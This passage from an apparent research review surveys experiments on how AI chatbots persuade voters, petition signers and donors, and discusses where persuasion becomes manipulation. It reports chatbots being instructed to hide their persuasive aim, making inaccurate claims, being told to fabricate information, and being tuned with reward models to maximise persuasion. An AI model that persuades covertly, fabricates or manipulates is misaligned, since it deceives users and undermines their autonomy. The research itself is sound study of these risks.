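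The shifts were larger elsewhere. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland, and quotes David Rand, a senior author, as saying that roughly one in ten respondents there switched their vote. The one-in-ten figure best describes people who did not initially support the chatbot's candidate. Among all the Canadians who talked with the standard chatbot promoting Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, the share planning to vote for him rose by 7 percentage points. In a separate experiment in Massachusetts, about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and support for it moved by more than 10 points.

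One explanation the researchers offer is that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, since few voters have heard as much about psychedelics. But the American presidential chatbots also had to persuade the other candidate's supporters and discourage them from voting in the same conversation, which may have made the message less clear.

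The election experiments had no control group that chatted about something neutral. The researchers compared the two groups that talked to opposing chatbots, which adds the two chatbots' effects together, or compared each person's answers before and after the conversation. Before-and-after changes can include drift, but drift alone would not move the two groups in opposite directions.

An average of 41 days later, 84 percent of the American participants answered again, and about a third of the three-point shift remained, or about one point.

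### What happened without facts

Lin and colleagues labelled the conversations for 27 strategies. One, empathic listening, covers validating a person's perspective and restating their points. Others include storytelling, stirring up anger and citing evidence. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success.

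Vargiu and Nai were also referees for the study, and they objected that the chatbots were polite and factual because their instructions required it. The researchers therefore added a version in Poland that was told only which candidate to support. According to the *Peer Review File*, it was still polite and relied on facts, though it told fewer stories. It was 1.8 points less persuasive than the standard version, well within the margin of error (95 percent confidence interval −6.3 to 2.7). Detailed instructions evidently aren't necessary, but the comparison can't show what politeness contributes, because both versions were polite.

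The researchers also tested chatbots with particular strategies removed. A Polish version that avoided tailoring its arguments to the individual was not detectably less persuasive. Versions in Canada and Poland that avoided facts and evidence shifted candidate preferences significantly less than the standard ones. In Canada, avoiding facts and evidence reduced the pro-Poilievre chatbot's effect on his share of planned votes from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. The effects on planned votes for his opponent, Mark Carney, and for the two Polish candidates did not differ detectably between versions, so the evidence is clearer for preferences than for planned votes.

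The instruction to avoid facts also barred the chatbot from using rationality, critical thinking or reason-based persuasion, which ruled out most arguments as well as most evidence. One reply compared Carney to a ship's captain and then to a gardener. A chatbot that argued carefully from principle, without statistics, might have been more persuasive.

### Uneven accuracy

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Lin and colleagues checked the claims with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and compared its judgments with those of a politically balanced group of people. They also had 12 models write opening arguments for Harris and Trump, and the pro-Trump arguments were consistently less accurate.

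Some of the accuracy ratings involve judgment. Perplexity marked down a claim that Harris had shown unwavering commitment on major issues, because she had changed her position on several. It also marked down a claim that economic growth demonstrated Trump's competence, because much of it continued a trend from the Obama years. Some readers would call the second claim one-sided rather than false. The size of the accuracy gap therefore depends partly on how strictly a fact-checker rates selective arguments.

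The less accurate chatbots were no more persuasive. This is weak evidence that falsehoods don't help persuade people, because the researchers did not vary accuracy at random.

### Language models and human persuaders

Studies up to the spring of 2025 suggested that language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. It estimated a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.09.

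On average, the models did about as well as the human persuaders, which doesn't mean that they failed to persuade anyone. The results also varied a good deal, and the researchers estimate that about three-quarters of that variation was beyond what chance would produce.

Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, the format nor the subject explained the variation on its own. When they considered all three together, models did better compared with people in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations. GPT-4 did better than the Claude 3 models, and models did better compared with people on health topics than on politics.

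The combined analysis accounts for 82 percent of the variation between studies, but it fits five adjustable terms to only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit them too closely. It also ranks GPT-3 above the newer GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Part of the problem is that every GPT-3 study used single messages and every Claude study used conversations, so an apparent difference between models could easily be due to the format.

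It was also unclear how models would do against people with proven skill at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The first three concerned ten British policy proposals. Participants typed messages to either a person or one of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

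The researchers gave the human experts substantial help. The tournament winners came from a four-round online contest with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

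| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 275 estimates exceeded the AI's average effect.

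### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

To try to close the gap, the researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written.

The debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

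Restricting the AI's message length and speed worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters.

The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker, and their ratings of how much they learned were also about 12 points lower. They felt less understood too, by about 7 points, so the restriction may have reduced rapport as well as information.

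This result may help explain the meta-analysis. Most of the earlier comparisons used single messages, many under 200 words, and a model has little chance to say more than a person when both must write a short message. However, the models in those studies were also older and probably less capable.

Human persuaders might do somewhat better outside the experiment. The software stopped them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, whereas a campaign worker can keep prepared answers on hand. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or doctor may be more persuasive.

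In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison between approaches is only correlational.

### Donations and signatures

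The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked with the AI gave about 21p more.

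The effect did not last. When the researchers offered the participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

For their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned each a real petition on a cause such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of mother pigs. They instructed the AI to seek a signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

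The second experiment compared eight strategies:

- stirring empathy and moral outrage
- making a concrete plan for when and how to act
- describing the participant as someone who acts on their values
- leading the participant from small commitments to larger ones
- asking the participant to imagine regretting inaction
- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about what one person's action achieves
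- letting the AI choose freely among all of these

All eight strategies raised the share of people who signed. The free choice raised it most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by concrete plans at 21.2 and growing commitments at 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points, although they were among the best ways to change attitudes.

Like the rent-control chatbot, the strategy of growing commitments builds on small agreements, but it leads people towards stronger commitments rather than a milder view. The result therefore provides little evidence about softened restatement.

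Attitude change did not predict signing the petition. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signatures was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

Eight strategies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed only modestly in how many signatures they produced, which left little variation to predict. The experiments are stronger evidence that ranking strategies by attitude change can mislead than that attitude change and signatures are unrelated.

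These correlations also compare versions of the chatbot rather than individuals, so someone whose opinion of a petition improved may still have been more likely to sign it. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures rose mainly among those who did. This may explain why the two outcomes diverged, since a chatbot can collect signatures by prompting supporters to act without changing anyone's mind.

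Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are easy, so neither result shows that a chatbot could persuade someone to switch parties in a real election or give a large sum every month.

### Why everyday effects are probably smaller

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in research. In the contest with human experts, they earned about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to keep reading long messages from someone who disagreed with them, whereas people outside a study can stop reading whenever they like.

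In the election experiments, the people who moved furthest were those who opposed the chatbot's candidate. They are also the least likely to start a conversation with that chatbot, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that getting them to do so would be a major challenge for a campaign. They also found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics and larger ones among people who trusted AI more, so a study that attracts people curious about AI may overstate the average effect.

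The choice of topic may also have inflated some results. The debaters picked the ten British proposals because they expected to argue for them persuasively, and every other persuader, including the AI, argued for the same ten. Randomly chosen political issues might have produced smaller shifts. In the election experiments, most participants discussed the issue they cared about most. The researchers expected this to increase the effect, but they accept that it could have had the opposite result, since participants may already have heard most of the arguments.

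The headline figures measure attitudes immediately after the conversation, before people had heard a reply from the other side or had time to forget. In the contest with human experts, 2,782 people rated the policy proposals again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

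Together with the American election result, this roughly indicates how quickly the effects fade. If a conversation moved someone's attitude by 10 points, perhaps 3 would remain after six weeks and between 1 and 2 after most of a year. The estimate combines different countries, topics and models, so the true figures could easily be higher or lower. It also covers only a single conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

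## Whether facts or conversational technique do the persuading

Chatbots seem to change people's minds mainly through the arguments and information they give, and less through warmth. The evidence for this looked strong in 2025 but has since become more mixed, because instructing newer models to use facts makes some of them more persuasive and others less so.

### Eight instructions compared

The largest test is the set of *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which the journal *Science* published in December 2025. They recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models argue with them about 707 political issues. For each conversation, a computer picked one of eight instructions at random:

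- give facts and evidence
- use deep canvassing
- tell stories
- show that other people agree
- use moral reframing
- argue in the manner of a parliamentary debate
- choose freely among all of these
- simply be as persuasive as possible

With the last, plain instruction, the chatbots moved people 8.34 points on the 100-point scale. With the information instruction, they moved people 10.60 points, or 27 percent more. The second-best instruction moved people only 1.37 points more than the plain one. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction.

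Lost time may explain part of the deep-canvassing result. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and participants could leave after two. A chatbot that spends its first turns asking questions has fewer turns left to make its case.

The experiments also varied the model, its training and what it knew about the person.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
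| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 |
| The information instruction instead of the plain one | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the person in advance | 0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the earlier GPT-4o. A simpler method, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, produced no detectable gain.

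The small figure for personal information fits an earlier result. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than untailored ones. In a conversation, though, even a chatbot that starts with no information about the person can respond to what they type. The 0.4 points measure the effect of knowing someone's age, party and opinions beforehand, and adapting to the person during the conversation could have a much larger effect.

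The advantage of conversation over a static message also has two possible sources. In a conversation, the chatbot can answer objections, and it can present many more facts than fit into a 200-word message. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

### Counting the claims

To find out why the information instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Its counts agreed well with professional fact-checkers' counts. The later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 when given the other instructions.

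Instructions that produced more claims also persuaded more people. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The experiments compared only eight instructions, so they can show that the relationship is positive but not how closely persuasion follows the number of claims.

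A computer assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims, so the 0.30 shouldn't be read as the effect of adding one fact. The information instruction also included picking facts the person was unlikely to know, addressing misconceptions and avoiding emotional appeals, any of which could have helped.

The results for persuasion training suggest that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The reward model may have picked claims that answered the person's objection better, or replies that were clearer or friendlier. Results for coached human debaters also suggest that the number of claims isn't enough, since they made many more claims without a clear gain in persuasiveness.

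Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

### The cost in accuracy

Most of the claims were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web access scored 466,769 of them from 0 to 100 and gave 81 percent a score above 50. But the share was lower under the information instruction than under the others. It fell from 78 to 62 percent for the later GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

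Other changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in the open models. The later GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

One explanation is that falsehoods persuade, since a model can make an invented statistic as striking as it needs to be. Another is that they are a by-product, because a model that has to produce 25 claims in ten minutes runs out of claims it can make reliably. To test this, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims,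 conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The by-product explanation therefore looks more likely.

It also seems possible to make chatbots more accurate without making them less persuasive. Training open models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by about 5 percentage points, and the models persuaded people about as well as before.

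The number of errors matters more to the person in the conversation than their cause. The researchers used their data to predict which combinations of model, training and instruction would be most persuasive, then examined 500 conversations that used them. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. They contained about 22 claims each, 30 percent of them inaccurate, so a person would hear six or seven inaccurate claims. The average conversation in the experiments had 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, or about one inaccurate claim.

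In this debate, "facts" means claims that sound factual, whether or not they are true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used conspiracy theories as a stand-in for poorly supported ideas and found that models can persuade people to believe those too.

### Newer models and a different result

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

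The first experiment compared four of the models with campaign advertisements. On tuition, the chatbots raised the share of people in support by 20.3 percentage points, and a 43-second campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6 percent of people and an advertisement about 6 percent. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers took the advertisement's figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The chatbots persuaded more of the people they reached on both issues, but people could spend up to eight minutes with them, so they may not have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

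Chen and colleagues then gave the models either a plain instruction to persuade or the information instruction from the *Levers* experiments, word for word. Averaged across models, the information instruction had no clear advantage. In the second experiment, which used newer models, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect on the share in support from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points.

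The table shows these effects in percentage points, along with ratings from 1 to 5 of how much rapport-building and hedging the conversations contained. The first figure in each cell is for the plain instruction, and the second is for the information instruction.

| Model | Effect | Rapport | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 → 20.3 | 3.4 → 3.2 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 → 13.6 | 2.6 → 2.6 | 1.9 → 2.4 |
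| GPT-5 | 20.4 → 11.0 | 3.3 → 2.7 | 3.1 → 3.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 → 13.7 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 2.3 → 2.9 |

GPT-5 changed more than the others. It became less warm, asked people far fewer questions about their situation (that rating fell from 4.0 to 2.8), and seldom suggested anything they could do. Claude and Grok added sources and numbers but kept most of their usual manner. GPT-5 may have lost its persuasiveness because it lost its rapport, but this is only a guess, since there were only four models and many things changed at once.

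The disagreement with the *Levers* experiments is also smaller when opinions are measured on the full five-point scale. The figures above count people who crossed into support or opposition. On the full scale, which is closer to the measure in *Levers*, Chen and colleagues found that the information instruction was slightly ahead on both issues in both experiments. The gains were at most about 1.5 percent of the scale's length, compared with 2.3 points out of 100 in *Levers*. Gemini 3's decline became a small gain on this measure, but GPT-5's decline remained, as did a smaller one for GPT-4.1.

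The same instruction had helped GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so the problem isn't common to all OpenAI's models. The comparison may explain part of it. Only the plain instruction asked for concise replies, and the information instruction also told the model to hide its aim of persuading. If some models respond badly to the information instruction, the AI that competed with human experts may have been less persuasive than it could have been, because Hackenburg and colleagues used the same strategy there.

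### Warm conversations and receptive people

Chen and colleagues also looked for techniques associated with larger changes of opinion. One model read samples of the conversations and proposed ten strategies. Another, GPT-5.2, rated all 4,790 conversations in the second experiment for each strategy.

A rating one point higher for rapport and affirmation was associated with 0.121 points more attitude change on the five-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.082 to 0.159), or 0.164 points more among conversations with the same model and instruction. Urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, had the strongest association, at 0.379. The association was negative for argumentative framing, which means rebutting the person and treating them as wrong (−0.334), and for hedging (−0.117). For named sources and numbers, it was 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

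Warmth could have had no effect and still appear to matter more than facts in these numbers, because it is easier to be warm to people who are already starting to agree. In one transcript, a participant who was unsure about tuition called the chatbot's reply "a fair point". The chatbot thanked them for seeing the value in its argument and called this "a big step". That praise would raise the conversation's rapport rating, but it came after the participant had begun to change their view. In another, the chatbot wrote that it was glad to be "on the same page" before telling the participant to contact their representatives, which it would be unlikely to suggest to someone who was still arguing.

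To see how large the distortion could be, suppose half of a group of tenants are receptive and move 1 point whatever the chatbot does, while the other half are resistant and move 0.2 points. The chatbot's warmth has no effect on anyone, but its conversations with 60 percent of the receptive tenants and 40 percent of the resistant ones are rated 4 for rapport, and the rest are rated 3. Tenants in the conversations rated 4 then move 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 points on average, and the others move 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 points. The difference of 0.16 points is almost exactly the association that Chen and colleagues found among conversations with the same model and instruction.

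Argumentative framing has the same problem in reverse, because a person who keeps objecting gives the chatbot more to rebut. Comparing conversations that share a model and instruction doesn't solve the problem, because each group still contains both receptive and resistant people.

Comparing the groups is more informative, because a computer assigned the models and instructions at random, which should spread receptive people evenly across the groups. The pattern does not hold in this comparison. Grok with the plain instruction had the highest rapport rating of the eight combinations but was the least persuasive. GPT-5 with the information instruction was the least argumentative but ranked second to last in persuasiveness. The eight combinations differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that warmth is useless, but it is a good reason not to treat the associations as effects.

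A human also rated 100 of the conversations, and those ratings correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.88 for sources and numbers, 0.61 for rapport and only 0.11 for hedging, so the hedging result is too unreliable to use. The rating for sources also measures something narrower than information density. A chatbot that tells a tenant "landlords often convert apartments when rents are capped" has made a checkable claim, but would score low because it names no study and gives no number. The near-zero association therefore suggests that citing sources adds little, but the content of the claims could still matter a great deal.

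### Conversation without new arguments

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024 with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and the other on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial position in one of four ways:

1. It wrote a single generic message.
2. It wrote a single message tailored to the person's background and politics.
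3. It argued its case over six turns of conversation.
4. It conducted a six-turn motivational interview, with an instruction not to introduce new arguments.

Most of these shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percent of the scale's length, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so they should have picked up an advantage as large as conversation had in *Levers*.

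Argyle and colleagues' design offers a possible explanation. They had a model summarise the main argument each participant received, and the summaries were much alike in all four versions. If people respond to the substance of an argument, spreading the same substance over six turns shouldn't make much difference. In *Levers*, the conversations may have contained more substance than the static messages. But nobody has counted the claims in Argyle and colleagues' conversations, and their study also used an older model and different issues than *Levers* did.

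The motivational interview is the closest these experiments come to testing conversational technique without facts. It had no detectable effect on attitudes about immigration, but it did change attitudes about schools, even though the chatbot supplied no arguments of its own. Evidently a chatbot doesn't always need to supply facts to persuade, perhaps because people who answer good questions sometimes come up with their own reasons.

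### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for these findings is that facts and arguments persuade people. The best evidence for it comes from conspiracy-theory experiments that removed one element of the conversation at a time. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4, each in one of eight versions of the conversation. The chatbot still reduced belief when it announced that it wanted to change the person's mind, when it was brief, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence.

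In a follow-up, the researchers told the model to skip the rapport-building and present the facts. "It still works just as well," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), though he expected that outright rudeness would hurt. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) randomly gave the chatbot either a neutral or a more human-like tone in conversations with 955 people and found no difference in how much participants' beliefs changed.

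These results may not carry over fully to politics. Evidence can contradict the belief that the moon landing was faked, but someone's support for rent control depends partly on their values, which a chatbot can't refute. A model that has to avoid evidence may also simply write worse replies, as Chen and colleagues point out about the similar test in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues.

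A second possibility is that rapport helps only by keeping people in the conversation long enough to hear the facts. This would fit the finding that good listening didn't make human canvassers' stories more persuasive. Most chatbot experiments can't test this explanation. Argyle and colleagues required everyone to complete six turns, so a pleasant manner couldn't have kept anyone longer. In *Levers*, people could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average, perhaps because the chatbots were already pleasant enough.

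That points to the third explanation, that models build rapport by default, so telling them to build more changes little. Frantzi and colleagues found validation in nearly all their feminism conversations, even when the model had no assigned stance. Claude, GPT-5 and Grok likewise received middling to high rapport ratings when their only instruction was to persuade. If the chatbot with the plain instruction is already warm, comparing it with one told to listen carefully measures the effect of extra warmth and shows almost nothing about the effect of having any warmth at all.

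This is a sound objection to the *Levers* comparison, but it doesn't apply to experiments that remove the chatbot's warmth. Although there are fewer of these and most concern conspiracy theories, they found no loss of persuasiveness. The first explanation is therefore the best supported, though having the right facts seems to matter more than having many. The second remains plausible for ordinary use, where people can close the window at any time. Sycophancy had no detectable effect in the feminism conversations, which is consistent with all three explanations.

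### An experiment that would separate them

A useful experiment would vary warmth while holding the arguments constant. One model could write the substance of each reply, and a second could then remove the validation, keep the usual amount or add more. That way, instructions about warmth wouldn't weaken the first model's arguments. The researchers would also need versions with and without factual evidence. They would let half the participants leave at any time and require the rest to finish.

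The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Removing the usual warmth | Adding extra warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts do the persuading | No change | No change |
| Rapport keeps people listening | Weaker effect, but only if people can leave | Stronger effect, but only if people can leave |
| Models are already warm enough | Weaker effect, even if people must stay | No change |

The researchers would have to measure everyone's attitude at the end, including people who left after one message, because a warmer chatbot might have kept those people in the conversation.

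Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. If answers still varied by about 20 points after adjusting for people's first ratings, researchers would need about 12,500 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the effect of warmth is 2 points larger when people can leave. That sample, for this comparison alone, is roughly a sixth of the number in the *Levers* experiments.

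## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A chatbot that persuades mainly with facts may seem less worrying than one that relies on charm. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. But a speaker can manipulate someone without saying anything false, and can also influence them harmlessly without giving any reasons. Philosophers have proposed more precise definitions, but all of them face counterexamples.

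### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. People can allow for an influence they know about, but they tend to feel "played" when they discover a hidden one afterwards.

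On this account, putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it exploits a bias that customers don't notice. A nutrition label isn't, because it openly gives shoppers information to think about. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative act can still be justified if it does enough good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden: a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. People often call nagging manipulative, yet the parent knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That may be true of many guilt trips, but a nagging teenager isn't trying to hide anything.

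Some philosophers argue that manipulators hide their intention rather than their influence. This version fits the rent-control dialogue well, since the tenant can see the chatbot's praise but not the instruction behind it. It doesn't cover the nagging teenager, whose intention is as obvious as the nagging.

### Bypassing reason

A second approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising is supposed to do. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives the counterexample of a politician who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The voters reason that he shares their values and vote for him. He seems to have manipulated them, but his plan depends on their reasoning.

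A broader definition of manipulation could cover every non-rational influence. It would then include graphic smoking warnings that give smokers no new information, and even dressing up for a job interview, since one good outfit is weak evidence of what someone is like at work.

Gorin also considers the view that manipulation subverts reasoning without bypassing it. This view accounts for his example of a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment that nine out of ten patients survive. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10 percent do not survive, and she refuses. This equivalence framing leads her to a decision that conflicts with her wish to try everything.

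But Gorin also describes a case in which the victim reasons without error. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and he knows that Jacques thinks life would be pointless without God. He shows Jacques the best available arguments that God does not exist, intending that Jacques kill himself, and Jacques does. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments.

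### Rational and manipulative persuasion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed and colleagues, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation in AI output. Output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that weaken the person's ability to decide for themselves.

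These definitions don't require the system to intend anything, which is useful because it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. But if a chatbot sent Jacques the same arguments on James's instructions, its output would count as rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome, so they could say only the outcome was harmful. Someone who thinks James manipulated his cousin will find this unsatisfying because it leaves out what James was trying to do.

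The researchers accept that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body. A chatbot could likewise follow an unfair paraphrase with an excellent argument.

Some philosophers have stopped trying to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shlomo Cohen, who thinks manipulation has clear cases and borderline ones but no sharp boundary. It also cites Anne Barnhill, who suggests identifying the feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether that feature is a problem.

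### What people call manipulative

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone trying to get them to do something they were reluctant to do, such as hand over money. Participants rated 40 techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated how harmful each technique was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions, both from 1 to 7.

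| Technique | Persuasion to coercion | Harm | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting logical reasons | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Giving compliments or flattery | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Treating someone as if they already behave as desired | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Applying peer pressure | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
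| Making threats | 6.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Muir and colleagues used participants' ratings to class 18 of 40 techniques as persuasive and 12 as manipulative or coercive. The other 10 fitted either group. Participants rated friendliness as the least harmful technique but also the best at hiding the speaker's intentions. Flattery was among the persuasive techniques.

People classed the more hidden techniques as persuasion and the more obvious ones as manipulation or coercion, which is the opposite of what the hidden-influence account predicts. This may be partly because the scale places manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, so a technique scores higher if it applies more pressure, but secrecy has no obvious place on the scale. Friendliness may also hide intentions well because most friendly people don't want anything.

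The list didn't include softened restatement or reframing. The closest technique to softened restatement was treating someone as if they already behave as desired, which was one of the ambiguous techniques. The study was also about requests that benefit the speaker, and people might judge the same techniques differently in a political conversation.

### Four questions

Following Barnhill's suggestion, four questions can identify what is wrong with a particular move, if anything. The table applies them to the rent-control dialogue.

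| | Validation | Softened restatement | Reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the restatement accurate? | Partly a guess, since the chatbot can't know how hard the tenant has thought | No, "every apartment" became "certain cases" | No, it starts from the milder view |
| Is the aim disclosed? | No | No | No |
| Does the new question bear on the old one? | It raises no new question | It raises no new question | Only loosely, because the city could build homes and cap rents |
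| Would the move still work if someone pointed it out? | Listening might, but flattery probably wouldn't | Probably not | Possibly, if the chatbot explained the connection |

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. There is little direct evidence about softened restatement, but in the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, attitudes shifted most when people failed to correct the false answer. A tenant who heard "I've described your view as milder than it is" would presumably correct the description.

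This test also has exceptions. A child's nagging still works when the parent knows about it, and explaining a joke can stop it being funny, even though telling it wasn't manipulative. A move that fails the test therefore deserves a closer look, but isn't necessarily manipulative.

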